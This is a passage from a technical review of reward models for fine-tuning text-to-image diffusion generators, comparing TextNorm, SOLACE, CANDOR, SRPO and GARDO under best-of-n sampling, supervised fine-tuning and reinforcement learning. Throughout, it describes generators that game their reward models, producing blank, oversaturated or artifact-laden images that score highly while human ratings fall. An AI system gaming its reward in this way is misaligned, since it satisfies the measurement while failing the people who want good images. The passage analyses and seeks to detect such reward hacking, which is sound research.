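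Such extreme values may rest on very few images. If a prompt has 49 good images and one bad one, AUROC depends only on where the bad one ranks. All three values for "one automobile" fit this case, and 0.08 would then mean that the bad image outscored 45 of the 49 good ones. One misjudged image has little effect on the average but could have a large effect on optimization. Best-of-n sampling, for example, selects a bad image if it has the highest score.

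### How far the comparison can be trusted

Kim and colleagues chose TextNorm's temperatures and the size of its disagreement penalty based on the average of AP@5, AP@10 and AP@25 on TIA2 itself. They also used a different ensemble rule for the composition set than for the other two sets. The raw reward models had no settings to adjust. It would have been fairer to tune TextNorm on some of the prompts and test it on the rest.

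The tuning involved only a few numbers, so it probably doesn't explain the large gains for five and six objects, but it could account for part of the 0.027 lead on the comprehensive set. Kim and colleagues have released the images, all three labels for each image, and the contrastive prompts, so other researchers could repeat the comparison with separate prompts for tuning and testing.

The results also leave out prompts whose images all have the same label, because AUROC needs at least one good and one bad image. This removes only four prompts from the counting set and five from the composition set. In the comprehensive set, only two of the 500 images for the ten prompts about written words are good. At least eight of those prompts must therefore be missing, so TIA2 provides almost no evidence about whether TextNorm can detect misspelled signs.

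Another limit is that every image comes from Stable Diffusion v2.1. Newer generators make different mistakes, which contrastive prompts based on older generators' common failures may miss.

### A similar comparison inside the generator

Recent work offers a separate check, without a reward model, on the idea of comparing an image's scores under different prompts. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) proposed SOLACE, the noise-prediction reward that Lee and colleagues found to favour simple images.

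Kim and Cho ran into the same weakness during training. When they trained on too many of the denoising steps, the generator learned to make blank or textureless images, on which the noise is very easy to predict. Training only on the last 60% of the steps prevented this. They reported that, with this restriction, SOLACE raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.65 to 0.71 and its score for rendering text from 0.61 to 0.67. When Lee and colleagues tested the published model under their own protocol, GenEval rose only from 0.687 to 0.692, and the text score stayed at 0.626.

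They proposed CANDOR as a replacement for SOLACE's reward. It uses the comparison with an empty prompt described in the previous section. With c for the image's prompt, the score is

D = log error(empty) − log error(c).

D is large when the prompt helps the generator predict the noise. If we treat −log error as a raw reward, D ranks images in the same order as a TextNorm score with the empty prompt as its only contrastive prompt.

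Before any training, Lee and colleagues tested the two rewards on 16 generated images per prompt. They paired images from the same prompt and measured how often each reward gave the more correct image a higher score. This resembles AUROC, except that automatic checks supplied the labels instead of people. On text rendering, CANDOR scored the more correct image higher in 63% of pairs and SOLACE's reward did so in 51%, which is close to chance. These results are similar to those already given for GenEval (60% and 48%).

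Kim and Cho argued that including the prompt when measuring the error reduces the risk of rewarding images that are easy to predict whatever the prompt. Lee and colleagues' measurements suggest that including it makes almost no difference. Among images for the same prompt, SOLACE's reward had a correlation of 0.999 with the same reward computed from an empty prompt. The prompt's effect is so small that it is visible only after subtracting the empty-prompt reward.

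In CANDOR, replacing the empty prompt with a random one from the same benchmark worked about as well, with 62% of pairs correct on GenEval and 61% on text rendering. In TextNorm, however, random prompts lowered PickScore's AUROC from 0.764 to 0.641.

Neither group explains this difference, but it may come from how well each raw reward already predicts human labels. SOLACE's raw reward is at chance, and nearly all of its variation between images is unrelated to the prompt. Subtracting the reward under almost any other prompt removes that variation without losing anything useful. PickScore is already well above chance, and the part of its score that depends only on the image may help predict human labels, for example by giving lower scores to images too malformed to show the requested objects. Subtraction removes that part too. Random prompts can also add errors, because an image may happen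 to resemble one of them for reasons unrelated to its faults. Well-chosen contrastive prompts can make up for these losses by testing for the mistakes the generator is likely to make.

If this explanation is right, the results with random prompts are closer than they look. CANDOR orders 61% or 62% of pairs correctly, and PickScore normalized with random prompts orders about 64% correctly, although the images and labels differ. Normalizing PickScore with only an empty prompt would help test the explanation. If agreement with human labels fell just as far, the main cause would be the lost information about the image. If agreement stayed about the same, chance resemblances to the random prompts would be the more likely cause. Testing CANDOR with close contrastive prompts, such as "three dogs" for "two dogs", would also be useful, since Lee and colleagues' comparison covered only empty and random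 prompts.

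## Selecting images and fine-tuning a model with the score

Kim and colleagues tested whether TextNorm's better agreement with human labels leads to better images. They used best-of-n sampling, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which optimize the reward with increasing strength. All the prompts came from TIA2, the benchmark they had used to tune TextNorm, and they kept the settings from that tuning.

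### Best-of-n sampling

Stable Diffusion v2.1 generated 16, 64 or 256 images for each of 90 prompts (30 from each TIA2 set), and each reward model selected the images it scored highest. The generator doesn't change, so this tests the reward models without any effect of training.

Selecting from more images optimizes the score more strongly. With n images to choose from, the KL divergence between the selected images and the generator's ordinary output is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 images and 4.5 for 256. Even 256 images is fairly mild optimization compared with Gao and colleagues' largest test on language models, where n = 60,000 gives a divergence of 10.0.

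Some reward models still led to poor selections. In the examples Kim and colleagues show, the images selected with BLIP-2 got worse as n grew, some selected with ImageReward showed objects only partly in view, and some selected with CLIP looked less realistic at higher n.

Annotators then compared the top four images for each prompt. TextNorm's choices had better text-image alignment than those of all four other reward models at every n. Against ImageReward and PickScore, TextNorm won on alignment two to three times as often as it lost, but its image quality was similar or slightly worse. Against CLIP and BLIP-2, it did notably better on both alignment and quality. Judging four images at once makes the test easier, though, because one bad image at the top of the ranking has less effect than it would if the developer kept only the top-ranked image.

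### Supervised fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues used 10 of the 30 prompts from each set. The generator made 100 images per prompt, and they kept the ten with the highest reward. They trained the generator for up to 1,000 steps to make the kept images more likely, and images with higher rewards had more influence on the training. Training changed only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory.

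The paper gives the quantity to maximize as the average over the selected images of

r · log p + β · log(p/p₀),

where r is the image's reward, p is the probability the fine-tuned model gives the image, p₀ is the probability the original model gives it, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The plus sign before β looks like a mistake, since it seems to reward the model for moving away from the original. But the images come from the original model. Averaged over all of that model's images, log(p/p₀) is the KL divergence with a minus sign in front. It is zero when the two models are identical and negative otherwise, so maximizing it keeps them close.

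p₀ stays fixed during training, so the second term has the same effect as adding β to every image's reward. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) derived this form of the penalty and noted that it makes the weights more equal. For example, without the added β, an image with a reward of 0.8 counts twice as much as one with a reward of 0.4. With β = 1, the weights become 1.8 and 1.4, so the first image counts only about 1.3 times as much.

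The argument about the sign depends on averaging over all the original model's images, but here the average covers only the best ten of each hundred. The penalty therefore pulls the model toward those ten more evenly and does nothing to preserve the other 90, so it is a weak safeguard against drifting from the original. Kim and colleagues tried values of β from 0 to 1 and kept the one that gave the most improvement.

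The reward models also score images on different scales. PickScore gave the two images in the deer-and-orange example almost equal scores. Scores that close would affect which ten images the generator trains on, but as weights they would barely change how much each image counts. ImageReward's scores can be negative, and a negative weight would train the generator to avoid an image. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the rewards, so part of TextNorm's advantage in this experiment could come from having scores between 0 and 1.

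### Reinforcement learning

The third method was DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). DDPO treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. At each step the generator has the prompt and a noisy picture, and its decision is which slightly less noisy picture comes next. Only the finished image gets a reward. The update follows the average of

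r · [∇ log p(step 1) + ∇ log p(step 2) + … + ∇ log p(step T)],

where ∇ log p(step) is the change in the generator's weights that would make that step more likely. Every step on the way to a high-reward image thus becomes more likely, relative to steps that led to low-reward images. Splitting the process up makes the calculation possible. The probability of a finished image depends on every path of noisy pictures that could have led to it, which is too much to add up, but each single step follows a normal distribution with a known formula.

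Kim and colleagues generated 256 new images per round and trained for up to 500 epochs. If an epoch is one round, a full run scores 128,000 images, compared with 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning.

Fan and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning trains the generator to imitate examples that the original model could already produce. Reinforcement learning trains on new images, which can include ones that the original model would almost never make. This allows larger improvements, but it also gives the optimizer more chances to find images that the reward model scores incorrectly.

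A KL penalty is more useful in this setting because it can be averaged over the fine-tuned model's own images. Suppose half the time the fine-tuned model makes a kind of image that the original makes once in a million tries, and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is 0.7 when averaged over the original model's images and 6.2 when averaged over the fine-tuned model's images. Fan and colleagues use the second version. They can't calculate it for finished images, so they add up the divergences of the individual denoising steps, which gives an upper bound. Kim and colleagues include a penalty of this general kind in their reinforcement learning objective but don't report its strength.

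### The human evaluation

To compare the fine-tuned models, Kim and colleagues generated eight images for each of the 30 prompts and divided them into two sets of four. Three annotators judged the resulting 60 sets, comparing the generator tuned with TextNorm to the original and to versions tuned with ImageReward and PickScore.

After supervised fine-tuning, TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost on text-image alignment, with similar or slightly better image quality in all three comparisons. After reinforcement learning, the gain in text-image alignment was larger, but image quality got worse.

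Sixty sets are enough to show an advantage of this size but not to measure it precisely. If they split 40 to 20 with no ties, the true win rate could plausibly be from 54% to 77%. The annotators also apparently saw images for the same prompts the generator had trained on, so the result doesn't show how well the improvement generalizes to new prompts.

Kim and colleagues suspect that image quality suffered because the annotators whose labels were used to tune TextNorm had mainly judged text-image alignment. Reinforcement learning, as the stronger optimizer, may have optimized alignment at the expense of image quality. This can't be the whole explanation, because normalization removes the part of a reward that depends only on the image, whatever the temperature, and labels that gave more weight to image quality could not have restored it.

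They propose training on several objectives, such as text-image alignment and image quality, each with its own reward model. Summing the rewards has had limited success. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), training the generator FLUX.1-dev on the sum of HPSv2 and CLIP scores reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, much as Hong and colleagues found with their combined rewards. It might be better to combine TextNorm with a reward specifically for detecting visual flaws, such as Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward, because it would measure some of what normalization removes.

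### Did TextNorm reduce reward hacking?

In the human evaluation, tuning with TextNorm gave better text-image alignment than tuning with ImageReward or PickScore. Kim and colleagues conclude that TextNorm effectively reduces overoptimization, but the evaluation doesn't show that the other two reward models caused any. Annotators never compared the generators tuned with ImageReward and PickScore to the original generator, so those generators may also have improved, but by less.

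Kim and colleagues used each reward model both to guide training and to decide when to stop. For each checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), they counted how many images scored higher than the original generator's images, and they took the earliest checkpoint where this count reached its maximum. A better reward helps with both, as they say, but the experiment can't show whether training with TextNorm produced better images throughout or TextNorm just picked a better moment to stop.

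The rule also ends training early if the count levels off while the average reward is still rising. That is sensible in practice, but the evaluation therefore didn't test what happens when optimization continues for too long. A test like Gao and colleagues' would collect human ratings at many checkpoints and plot them against the KL divergence for each reward. Kim and colleagues instead show sample images from heavily optimized generators, in which the TextNorm images degrade less than the others. The figure is the paper's most direct evidence on overoptimization, but it consists of a few selected examples.

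The results may also depend on the generator. Stable Diffusion v2.1 is close to versions 1.5 and 2.0, which Ba and colleagues class as weaker generators that older reward models can still improve. On a generator that already follows prompts well, TextNorm would have less room to improve text-image alignment but could reduce image quality just as much.

### Contrasting wanted and unwanted qualities

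Two methods from 2025 tackle reward hacking on newer generators. The first is SRPO (Semantic Relative Preference Optimization), the method behind Shen and colleagues' comparison of one image's scores under two prompts. An HPS score is proportional to the product of an image vector and a text vector. The difference between the two scores is therefore proportional to

image vector · (wanted text vector − unwanted text vector),

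so only features that distinguish the two texts, such as realism, can raise the reward.

SRPO also changes which denoising steps the generator learns from. Earlier methods that follow the reward model's gradient back into the generator train only the last few steps, because going further back takes a lot of computation and is unstable. Shen and colleagues add known noise to a finished image, have the generator predict a small part of that noise, and remove the rest exactly. This gives the reward model a recognizable picture even at early steps. When they used PickScore as the reward and trained only on late steps, annotators more often marked the results as oversaturated, too smooth or lacking detail.

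The SRPO paper compared SRPO with three existing training methods and with Direct-Align, the paper's own training procedure with the ordinary HPS reward. All the methods started from FLUX.1-dev and used HPS. People rated images for 500 prompts, and the last two columns give the percentage of images they rated excellent.

| Method | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Realism | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
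| Untuned FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 0.668 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

All four methods that used the ordinary reward raised HPS but lowered the share of images that people rated excellent overall. This pattern defines reward hacking. The TextNorm paper has no equivalent measurement for its baselines.

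SRPO greatly improved realism, but its score on GenEval, which measures how well images follow prompts, fell slightly. TextNorm instead improved text-image alignment, though image quality fell when it was used in reinforcement learning. Both results fit the differences between the prompts each method compares.

Both methods also depend on the reward model recognizing those differences. "Painting" is the most common style word in the HPS training data and gave SRPO its best results. "Cyberpunk" is much rarer, and training with it produced grid-like artifacts and little overall improvement in human ratings.

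### Penalizing only doubtful images

Another approach keeps the reward but applies the KL penalty more selectively. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that penalizing every image slows learning because it also holds back images that deserve their high rewards. They show this with the optimal solution to the KL-penalized problem. If one image's reward is higher than another's by Δ, training multiplies its relative probability by exp(Δ/β), whether or not the higher reward is correct. A large β therefore limits the benefit from correct rewards as much as the damage from wrong ones.

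GARDO therefore looks for images whose training rewards seem too high. For each image, it calculates the share of other images in the batch that the image outscores on the training reward, then subtracts the average share that the image outscores on two other reward models, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 35% on average on the other two gets a doubt score of 0.60. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest doubt scores, about 10% of the total.

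TextNorm's disagreement penalty has a similar purpose, but it lowers the score whenever the two reward models disagree, whichever is more favourable. GARDO singles out an image only when the training reward is higher than the others. Because GARDO compares rankings, the scales of the reward models don't matter.

GARDO also resets the reference point of the KL penalty to the current model whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 updates if it hasn't. The penalty then limits how fast the generator changes, but no longer limits how far it can move from the original. GARDO also gives extra weight to good images that differ from the others for the same prompt, which is meant to keep the generator from making nearly identical pictures.

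He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. They did not use HPSv3 or PickScore in training. Diversity measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
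| GARDO without the diversity part | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, though HPSv3 and PickScore both ended slightly below their starting values. With only the selective penalty and the resets, the drop was larger, so the diversity part matters more than its supporting role suggests. The ordinary KL penalty gave the best HPSv3 and PickScore results but a much smaller gain on GenEval. Whether GARDO or the KL penalty is better depends on how much a developer values correct objects and counts over general appeal. He and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the images.

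They also tested generators on higher object counts than those in training. After training on one to nine objects, a generator tuned with GARDO produced exactly ten objects 38% of the time, compared with 28% for one tuned without a penalty and 9% for one tuned with a strong penalty on every image. The untuned model did so 1% of the time. A strong penalty can therefore prevent a generator from learning useful skills as well as from hacking the reward.

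As an alternative to GARDO, He and colleagues tried training on a weighted sum of rewards, with 80% of the weight on correctly written text and 10% each on ImageReward and Aesthetic Score. The generator took much longer to learn to write text than it did with GARDO. Slower learning is therefore another drawback of the remedy Kim and colleagues suggest, at least when the objectives conflict.

### Signs of reward hacking during training

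The usual warning sign of reward hacking is a training reward that keeps rising while other measures of the images get worse. These measures can be reward models not used in training, the diversity of the images, or human ratings, and they sometimes give conflicting results.

Diversity can fall even as scores for single images improve, so a developer who checks only those scores would miss the drop. In another experiment with GenEval as the reward, He and colleagues applied GARDO to a different reinforcement learning algorithm, DiffusionNFT. GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.95, HPSv3 from 9.70 to 12.17 and PickScore from 22.40 to 22.59, but diversity fell by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57.

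Scores from other reward models can also rise as images get worse, because these models may share the flaws of the one used in training. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, PickScore and ImageReward rose under all four methods that used the ordinary HPS reward, while people's overall ratings fell. GenEval scores fell in all four cases, but they also fell slightly with SRPO, whose images people liked far better. Developers can therefore use automatic measures to find possible problems, but people still need to rate images from several checkpoints.

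TextNorm's raw scores provide another check without extra computation. If the normalized reward rises while the raw score for the original prompt stays flat, the gain comes only from images that fit the contrastive prompts less well. This may be a real correction, such as removing a stray third dog from an image meant to show two, or the generator may be exploiting the reward model. A second set of contrastive prompts, kept out of training, would help distinguish these cases, because a real correction should raise the normalized reward on both sets.
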